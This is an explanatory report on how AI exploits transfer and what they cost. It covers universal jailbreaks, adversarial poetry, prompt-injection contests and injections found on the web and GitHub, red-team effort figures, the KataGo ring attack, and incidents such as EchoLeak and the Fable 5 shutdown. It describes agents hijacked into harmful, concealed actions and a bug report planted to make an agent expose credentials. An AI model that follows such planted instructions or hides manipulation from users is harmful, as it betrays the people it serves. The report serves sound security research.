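Research on attacks that work on many models began with images. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single patterns, almost invisible to people, that made an image classifier mislabel most photographs. The patterns often fooled classifiers of other designs too. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised text jailbreaks on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), these jailbreaks succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

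Hofer and colleagues used the same optimisation method for prompt injections and found much less transfer to leading models. They took injections that worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. The table gives the success rates of the injections they optimised for many tasks at once.

| Target | Relation to the original model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | The original | 47.5% |
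| Qwen3-32B | Same family, larger | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Same family, much larger | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Same family, with extended reasoning | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Different developer | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Different developers | Under 2% |

The drop between families reflects both how dissimilar the models are and how hard some of them are to attack directly. Even the injections that the automated search developed against GPT-5 itself succeeded less than 5% of the time. The optimisation method also tends to produce near-gibberish, and tricks in ordinary language may transfer better. The contestants' emails succeeded 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, another developer's model that was specially trained to resist prompt injection.

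Transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured what share of the tasks on which injections hijacked one model also ended in a hijacking of another. The average was 82.5% starting from GPT-5 and 39.1% starting from DeepSeek-R1. The injections that work on the most robust model seem to be roughly a subset of those that work on weaker ones, so an attacker might do best to search against the most robust model available. But many injections work on weaker models anyway, which would raise the GPT-5 figure even if the models' flaws had little in common.

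*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that most attacks in public competitions also suited one model and one goal. However, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a near-identical template that worked on nine models.

Sometimes a style of writing can jailbreak many models. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each one once to 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe, ranging from 0% for GPT-5-nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, reprinted from the New York Times, gives the number of systems as 31. That figure probably comes from a follow-up by the same group, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues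 (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*.

The group selected the 20 poems itself, so its larger test is a better guide to how well poetry works in general. In that test, a language model turned 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 43%. The increase was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models, 7 for OpenAI's and 3 for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to the poems than to the plain requests.

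The technique is universal in that it works across many kinds of harmful request, but it does not work on every model. Even the most successful of the 20 poems failed on four of the 25 models. The three language models that judged the answers were also among those tested, which may have biased their judgments, although human reviewers of 600 answers largely agreed with them. Galisai and colleagues later tried five other disguises, including theological and bureaucratic language, on their 31 models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 3.84% to about 55%. Anthropic's models again did best, at about 17%, so developers can evidently reduce this weakness, even if none has removed it.

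*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* helps explain why transfer is so uneven. Pairs of models with very similar internal representations never showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity therefore seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. An attacker who doesn't know how similar two models are still has to test the exploit.

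### The attack on Go programs

The most complete history of an exploit and its attempted fixes comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the work began, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. Much like the malicious car buyer who practises on his own vehicle, the attacker could query this copy for its response to any position but could not see its weights.

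When KataGo chose moves without looking ahead, one attacker won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to end them too early. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. So they trained another attacker against the patched program, and this one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it.

The ring attack worked even when KataGo looked far ahead. It won 97% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 search steps per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million steps per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker was not a good Go player, and human amateurs could beat it.

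The attacking program transferred poorly. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, partly because it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. People used the exploit much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer assistance. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other players have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The attacking program's results alone would have greatly understated how many programs shared the flaw.

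Laboratory experiments cannot show how quickly attackers find or share exploits outside the lab, because the researchers choose the exploits, the targets and the number of attempts. KataGo offers one hint. It had been public since 2019 and had many users, including professional players, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before them. Other players reproduced the attacks after the researchers described them. According to The Spokesman-Review, people spread some chatbot jailbreaks widely online and keep others secret so that developers won't fix them.

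From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the ring attack. By May 2023, a new version using only 32 search steps per move won all 50 test games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move.

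In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others, and beat all three with newly trained attackers.

| Defence | Against the known attack | Against new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | Stopped the original attacker | Lost 91% of games at 512 search steps; a later version lost 56% at 65,536 steps |
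| Nine rounds of finding an attack and retraining against it | Lost only a few per cent of games to earlier attackers | Lost 81% at 512 steps and 4% at 4,096; lost 42% at 65,536 to an attacker from the last round |
| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% at 512 steps | Lost 78% at 65,536 steps |

Most of the new attackers still used rings. Humans find the variations subtle and about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one ring could still lose to the next. It had apparently learned particular examples from retraining, but not the general idea. The different neural network also failed, so the flaw probably did not come from KataGo's network design. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that plays almost entirely against itself may never meet certain strategies. They also found a new exploit, unrelated to rings, that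 made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, with disastrous results.

The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. After nine rounds of retraining, a new attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the original KataGo. Training the new attacker took about 1,400 days on a single graphics processor, which is a lot for a hobbyist but less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as retraining the program to defend against them.

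Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been one of the easier settings for achieving robustness, because the programs are so much better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves. A language model, by contrast, has to handle almost any text.

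## What red-teaming shows about the cost of the first exploit

If finding an exploit costs S and each use costs r, the average cost over n uses is S/n + r. When copies have the same set-up, r is often close to zero, so who can afford the attack depends largely on S. Suppose an expert who charges $200 an hour needs seven hours to find a jailbreak. The search costs $1,400, which is a lot for one curious user but comes to $1.40 each if a thousand users share the result.

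The best estimates of S come from red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They measure their effort in hours of expert work, dollars of usage charges or attempts per success. A successful test shows how much effort was enough for those testers, with their skill and access. A failed test gives only a lower bound on the effort needed, and only for the methods they tried.

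Many of these tests look for universal jailbreaks, because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If a jailbreak works on 95% of exchanges and one refusal ends the attempt, the chance of completing 100 exchanges is about 0.6%. OpenAI argues that the effort rises exponentially for an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each exchange. That is true if a refusal ends the attempt, but if the attacker can retry each step, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

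### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The longest public record comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the safeguards of leading AI companies. In his 2025 talk, Davies said that his team had jailbroken every model it tried to. Some of the latest models from different developers took about 30 minutes, and others took about five hours. The time varied even more with the type of request. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get answers on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

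AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, also records universal jailbreaks for every system tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so an attacker would have lost little accuracy by using one.

The report also compares two systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier one for biological misuse and over seven hours for the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. But the testers broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, and had to invent a new one for the later system. The 10 minutes are therefore closer to the time needed to reuse an exploit, which can be done quickly once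 someone has published it, and the seven hours are closer to the time needed to find one. Safeguards did improve, since a known attack was no longer enough, but the figures don't show that finding an exploit became 40 times harder.

AISI attributes the differences between systems mostly to how much their developers invest in safeguards. More capable models were not much harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Open-weight models were among the quickest to break, because an attacker can easily remove their trained refusals and switch off any classifiers around them.

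Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric". The hours cover the work on one model but not the two years his team had already spent learning how to attack such systems. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. The figures are probably most informative about the few attackers who resemble the testers.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In later tests of OpenAI's models, AISI's red team found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks in about six hours, Digital Today reports. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model worked over several turns.

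AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and did not appear to make the model less capable.

The testers had far more access than an ordinary attacker. They could read the reasoning of the separate model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of its policy, and saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An outsider would need longer, though nobody has measured how much longer.

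The successive rounds show how repairs affect the effort needed to find the next exploit. If the fixes had removed most of the flaws, later rounds should have found nothing. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. This fits the earlier calculation, in which blocking one of many working tricks leaves the next search about as easy as the last.

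OpenAI also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor. It tested the best jailbreak it found on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The jailbroken model completed 83% of the tasks with the blocking safeguards off, almost the same as without the jailbreak, and 10% with them on. After further fixes, it completed none. Four private red-teaming organisations spent more than a month on the same problem, with privileged access similar to AISI's, and OpenAI mitigated everything they reported before it launched the model.

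The system card shows that a very large automated search can miss flaws that other searchers find. It doesn't directly show that a few experts achieved more in hours than the automated search did in 700,000 hours, because it gives no success rates for AISI's jailbreaks on the same tasks, and the experts could see inside the safeguards. OpenAI considers it likely that every model has some universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to discover.

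### One success in 3,700 hours

The figure was much higher in Anthropic's public test of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, people spent over 3,700 hours attacking the classifiers and found only one fully successful universal attack.

One success in 3,700 hours is weak evidence about the average search time. If successes came at random and at a constant rate, the average could be anywhere from about 660 to about 146,000 hours (at 95% confidence). The total also combines the hours of whoever succeeded with those of people who never came close, so it can't be compared with the seven hours of an experienced team that shares its findings.

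Even if the next attack took 3,700 hours, it would cost $740,000 at the illustrative $200 an hour, or $74 for each of 10,000 users. That price would exclude a lone amateur, but perhaps not a state or a large criminal group, which would have to pay again only when the developer closed the hole. AISI later developed an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks past these classifiers for about $330 in usage charges, and past OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210. However, this took months of research and used accounts exempt from bans.

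### A price in dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for four flagship models. The researchers work with FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that built the test around a minimum standard it proposes for safeguards. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

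The 360 harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one area. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it failed on more than half. They ran the tests in June and July 2026.

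| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Random-search spending per jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These counts give the chance that a new trick works, which theory could not provide. For a random combination of known techniques, the chance was 6.3% on Grok 4.5 and 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, both higher than the 1% assumed in the earlier examples. An attacker trying combinations at random would need about 16 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and about 56 for Gemini.

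The expert's choices worked 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, although the expert had not tailored them to either model. Knowing which techniques tend to work therefore raised the success rate about 12-fold on one model and 26-fold on the other. However, the expert relied on a small set of effective techniques, so many of the 385 jailbreaks are similar combinations rather than separate flaws. Random and expert-chosen attacks also did best against the same models in the same areas, which suggests that expertise mainly helped exploit weaknesses that random search had already revealed.

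The $58 and $278 averages are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak faces a different cost, because he has to confirm that it works reliably and may waste money on near-copies of failed attempts. With these costs included, Timm and colleagues estimate that the first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the area. These estimates assume that the attacker screens candidates cheaply before testing them fully. Without screening, the ranges rise to $719–$954 on Grok and $1,900–$6,200 on Gemini.

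Biology is the exception, as random search found no universal jailbreak for biological threats on any of the four models. In the paper, a jailbreak needed to pass in only one area to count, which contradicts FAR.AI's claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every area tested. The expert-chosen combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more, so its developer seems to have strengthened biology without much benefit to the rest.

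Where their search found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues estimated with 95% confidence that finding a first one would cost more than $14,200. If three in every 1,000 random combinations worked, a search of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 0.3%. A longer search that still found nothing would have given a higher bound, so the $14,200 partly reflects when the researchers stopped. It also applies only to attackers who search in the same way.

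All of these prices leave out the labour of building the toolkit, so they are too low for an attacker who starts without one. Two other limitations may make the prices too high. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked, so the true counts may be higher. The researchers also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because these would have cost too much to run on so many combinations, and they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. However, they did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, so some of the jailbreaks may have been less useful than they appeared.

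The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices, since it stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions. The ranking matters most to attackers who can choose their target. Someone who wants dangerous information can go to whichever capable model is cheapest to break, however robust the others are. An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't have that choice, because he has to defeat the model his victim uses.

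### Prompt-injection competitions

Public competitions show how many attempts people make for each prompt injection that works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer in 41 simulated scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and concealed the manipulation in its reply to the user.

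The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, or about one success in 200 attempts, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about one in 12. A patient person, or a program that generated attempts automatically, could therefore exploit even the most robust model. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, so differences in attention probably don't fully explain the gap. But a few skilled participants influenced the results disproportionately, so a beginner would probably do worse than these averages.

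Participants also knew more than most real attackers would, because they saw the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action the agent was supposed to take. The organisers therefore regard the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. However, participants had to conceal the manipulation, which excluded some injections that would have done harm in practice.

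Successes accumulated at a nearly constant rate per attempt throughout the contest. This is only weak evidence that many exploits remained to be found, because two factors could have kept the rate from falling as participants used up the easy ones. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a slight rewording of a known exploit counted as a new success, and participants gained experience as the contest went on.

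A successful injection could often be reused for another purpose. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, produced one injection that caused policy violations in 58% of the test tasks on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B, which are from other developers. These were among the best of a very large number of attacks, but an attacker needs only one good injection, and a contest with hundreds of participants is an efficient way to find one.

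### When a search finds nothing

Red-teaming results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the test. FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques and found no universal jailbreak, while AISI found some in every round. These results are compatible because FAR.AI used fixed attacks through the ordinary interface, whereas AISI's experts could invent new ones and watch how the safeguards reacted. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI had needed only about six hours to find one. A developer who cited only FAR.AI's results would mislead readers about how much effort a determined expert needs.

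Sometimes an attacker needs no exploit. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test of whether the model, with its safeguards in place, could tell dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. The model refused 66% of the high-risk questions, compared with over 90% for the best models on this test. AISI has likewise found that some systems answer certain malicious requests directly. FAR.AI's prices don't apply to such requests, because it chose ones that the models almost always refused unless someone used a jailbreak.

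The public record probably also leaves out some successful searches. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks to sign confidentiality agreements. The companies grade the submissions themselves, using unpublished criteria, and have a commercial reason to play down serious findings. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and so has a stake in how they treat outside testers, but the companies themselves set the confidentiality terms. Those terms make it hard for outsiders to know how many exploits people have found or how long they took to find them.

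Some developers have no dedicated channel for jailbreak reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step instructions for building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

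## What happened when exploits reached deployed systems

An exploit's effect depends on how far it spreads, how long it keeps working and how quickly the developer can repair the deployed copies. Researchers have tracked exploits on public forums and websites, and four well-known cases show what happened to particular products.

### Jailbreaks in circulation

The most detailed history, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covers ChatGPT's first year. The researchers collected 1,405 jailbreaks posted between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 632 posted only once. But 28 accounts kept revising and reposting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active account shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

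Many of the jailbreaks were variants of each other, so Shen and colleagues sorted them by wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. On average, two accounts shared jailbreaks from each of these small families over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared jailbreaks from each of the 11 largest families across seven sites or servers over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users pass on the jailbreaks that work and drop the rest. Their tests support this only weakly, because jailbreaks from the small families succeeded on an early version of GPT-3.5 almost as often as those from the large ones.

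One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Shen and colleagues think the delay may have been deliberate, since Discord users had asked each other not to post jailbreaks publicly in case someone detected them. Public counts therefore probably miss many of the newest jailbreaks. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it tracked across online communities appeared first on Discord. Those from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. These rates are far below those of 2023, although the models and tests were different.

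Shen and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3.5 the same forbidden questions to see how long jailbreaks kept working. The table shows the share of attempts that produced an answer.

| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | No jailbreak | Jailbreaks from the 11 largest families | Other jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

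The rates without a jailbreak are high because the questions included topics the model often didn't refuse, such as political lobbying and legal advice. The jailbreaks had a clearer effect on questions about illegal activity, raising the March version's rate from about 5% to 52%.

By November, adding a jailbreak usually made the model less likely to answer. The new version refused even to add one and one if the question came with a jailbreak that no longer worked, which suggests that OpenAI had taught the model, or a filter in front of it, to recognise jailbreak texts. Small changes in wording got around this fix, raising the highest success rate among jailbreaks in the large families from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original text.

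The repair was also slow. Jailbreaks worked about as well in June as in March. Five succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of those had been online for over 240 days. Everyone who used the November version got the repair at once, but an app still running the March version would have remained vulnerable.

None of these figures shows how many people used a jailbreak. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulated use from the votes that visitors to one sharing site, Jailbreak Chat, gave each jailbreak during 2023. It assumed that novices choose whatever is popular and that experienced users follow the latest trend. In the simulation, different jailbreaks went viral at different times and grew to dominate the daily total. Exploits may plausibly spread this way, but votes are a much less reliable measure of use than developers' own records of what people typed.

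### Instructions planted for AI models to read

Prompt injections are easier to count than jailbreaks because many are on public web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched a copy of 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387. People reused 54 templates for 95% of the injections. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection.

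In the main sample, site operators had placed about 81% of these injections on their own sites, often to detect bots or spoil the data they collect. Most of the injections were not attacks on the public. Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to extract secrets or a model's standing instructions, and 1,521 were meant to manipulate reputations, for example by making a model recommend a product or give a job candidate a good review.

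The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, in four formats. The models followed the injections in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for models whose developers keep the weights private. In some of the other runs, the injection failed only because the page was too long for the model, so those runs provide little evidence about the model's robustness.

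A few injections could work far more often than the 0.6% average. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases typical of known injections, so they would have missed new or subtle ones, which may work better. They cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

A successful injection can do more damage on GitHub, where AI agents read bug reports from strangers and often have permission to change code or use passwords. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display to people but an agent still receives. They found 2,281 hidden texts directed at AI. About two-thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, or about one attack per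 3.3 million items searched.

Some of the attackers had prepared carefully. More than half of the attacks targeted the agents that a project uses to sort reports, review code or run automatic checks, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields. In July 2026, for example, somebody filed an apparently ordinary bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. It contained hidden instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate reports to expose one of the project's access credentials. An attack written for one set-up like this would probably work less well elsewhere than a generic command, even against other copies of the same model.

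When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After they removed the hidden comments from the text, no model carried out any. A project can block this kind of attack without changing the model's weights, although an attacker could still put instructions in the visible text. Both studies tested obedience offline, so neither measured how many deployed agents followed a planted instruction.

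### Cylance's antivirus software, 2019

One of the earliest cases of a shared exploit in a commercial AI product involved CylancePROTECT, antivirus software from a subsidiary of BlackBerry that used a machine-learning model to classify files as safe or dangerous. In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that they had found a bias in the model that let them make malicious files look safe without changing what the files did. The method worked on all ten malicious programs they took from a list of the most common in May 2019, and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

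The researchers called this a universal bypass, meaning that one method worked on nearly any malicious file. The company disputed the word "universal" and said the technique got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. The bypass failed on 10% of files, but these were the same files for every customer with the same version of the model, because the model gives a file the same score on each machine. Only their other protections could make some of these customers safer than others.

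CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, issued an advisory covering the products as they were before 21 July 2019. BlackBerry Cylance corrected the scoring on its own servers first and then sent an update to customers' machines, so machines that received the update late stayed exposed for longer. Skylight demonstrated the exploit in its own tests, but nobody has publicly identified a customer who was attacked with it.

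### EchoLeak, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a prompt injection against it called EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, instructions in the email could make Copilot leak confidential information from the company's files to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

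According to Aim, Copilot's default configuration was vulnerable, which would have put most organisations that used it at risk. Microsoft said that no customers were affected. The employee might have noticed nothing unusual during an attack, so the reliability of that statement depends on whether Microsoft could have recognised one in its records.

Microsoft had already put a classifier in front of Copilot to detect prompt injections, but Aim's email got past it. Customers all shared this filter, so it gave them no independent protection. Aim reported the flaw in January, and because Copilot ran on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft fixed it there by May without customers having to install anything. During those months, however, customers had no way of knowing that they needed to protect themselves.

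### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In the best-documented case, the response to an exploit affected far more people than the exploit itself is known to have affected. Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

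Three days later, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models remained available.

The government cited national security authorities but did not explain its concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known time the US has used export controls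 on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

Anthropic understood that the directive was about a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had written a report on a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says only that the government became aware of this report. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) says that Amazon engineers gave the report to the Commerce Department on 12 June, hours before the models went offline.

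Anthropic believes the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could also reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If this is right, attackers had no reason to use Fable 5 for these tasks. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself while trying to get its product back. It also says that government researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but that judgement is about the safeguards in general, not this jailbreak.

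A narrow jailbreak can still work on every copy. Anthropic said that "hundreds of millions of people" had access to the model, and any of them who learned the technique could presumably have used it. What they would have gained is a separate matter, and the dispute over whether such a jailbreak justified a recall was mostly about that gain. (Anthropic has since drafted a scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks.)

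The models came back in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The government technology news site MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. Anthropic says its commitments include earlier access for government testers, quick notice of significant jailbreaks and dedicated teams for joint research.

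Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. If 1% of attempts still got through at random, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the model may give some information in those cases, but too little to help an attacker. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it might detect a user who made 100 attempts. However, the 99% figure covers only one technique. The history of GPT-3.5 suggests that success rates for reworded versions would be more informative, and Anthropic has not given any. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work than the old one.

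Nobody has documented any misuse of the Amazon technique. At the time of the directive, Anthropic said it hadn't received a report of a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The documented harm came from the shutdown. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products lost it without warning, even if all their users were American and the directive didn't cover them. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every internal tool that called the model, directly or indirectly, and disable or reroute it. Because Anthropic ran every copy itself or through a few cloud providers, it could withdraw all of them within hours, but it couldn't easily withdraw only some.

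In a separate dispute, an AI researcher posted what he called another jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model to continue after it had refused, and did not disable the independent classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. Both accounts may be accurate, because a method can defeat the weights that all copies share and still fail against the whole product. The number of recorded exploits therefore depends partly on whether people count those that defeat the model or only those that defeat the product.

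### Moonshot's Kimi models, July to September 2026

In July 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, found that it could jailbreak Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The models then gave advice on biological weapons and contract killings. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that after the jailbreak the model would discuss any subject and volunteer suggestions on other dangerous ones. If his description is accurate, the jailbreak was universal in the sense that it worked for every subject. Mindgard did not show that the advice would work in practice.

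According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian article that gives the fullest account of the BBC's report, Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later. On 12 September, 47 days after the first email, Mindgard published a blog post that left out the essential details of the method. Mindgard said Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed contributions from third parties and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. Aliyeva's *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* adds that Moonshot started an internal investigation.

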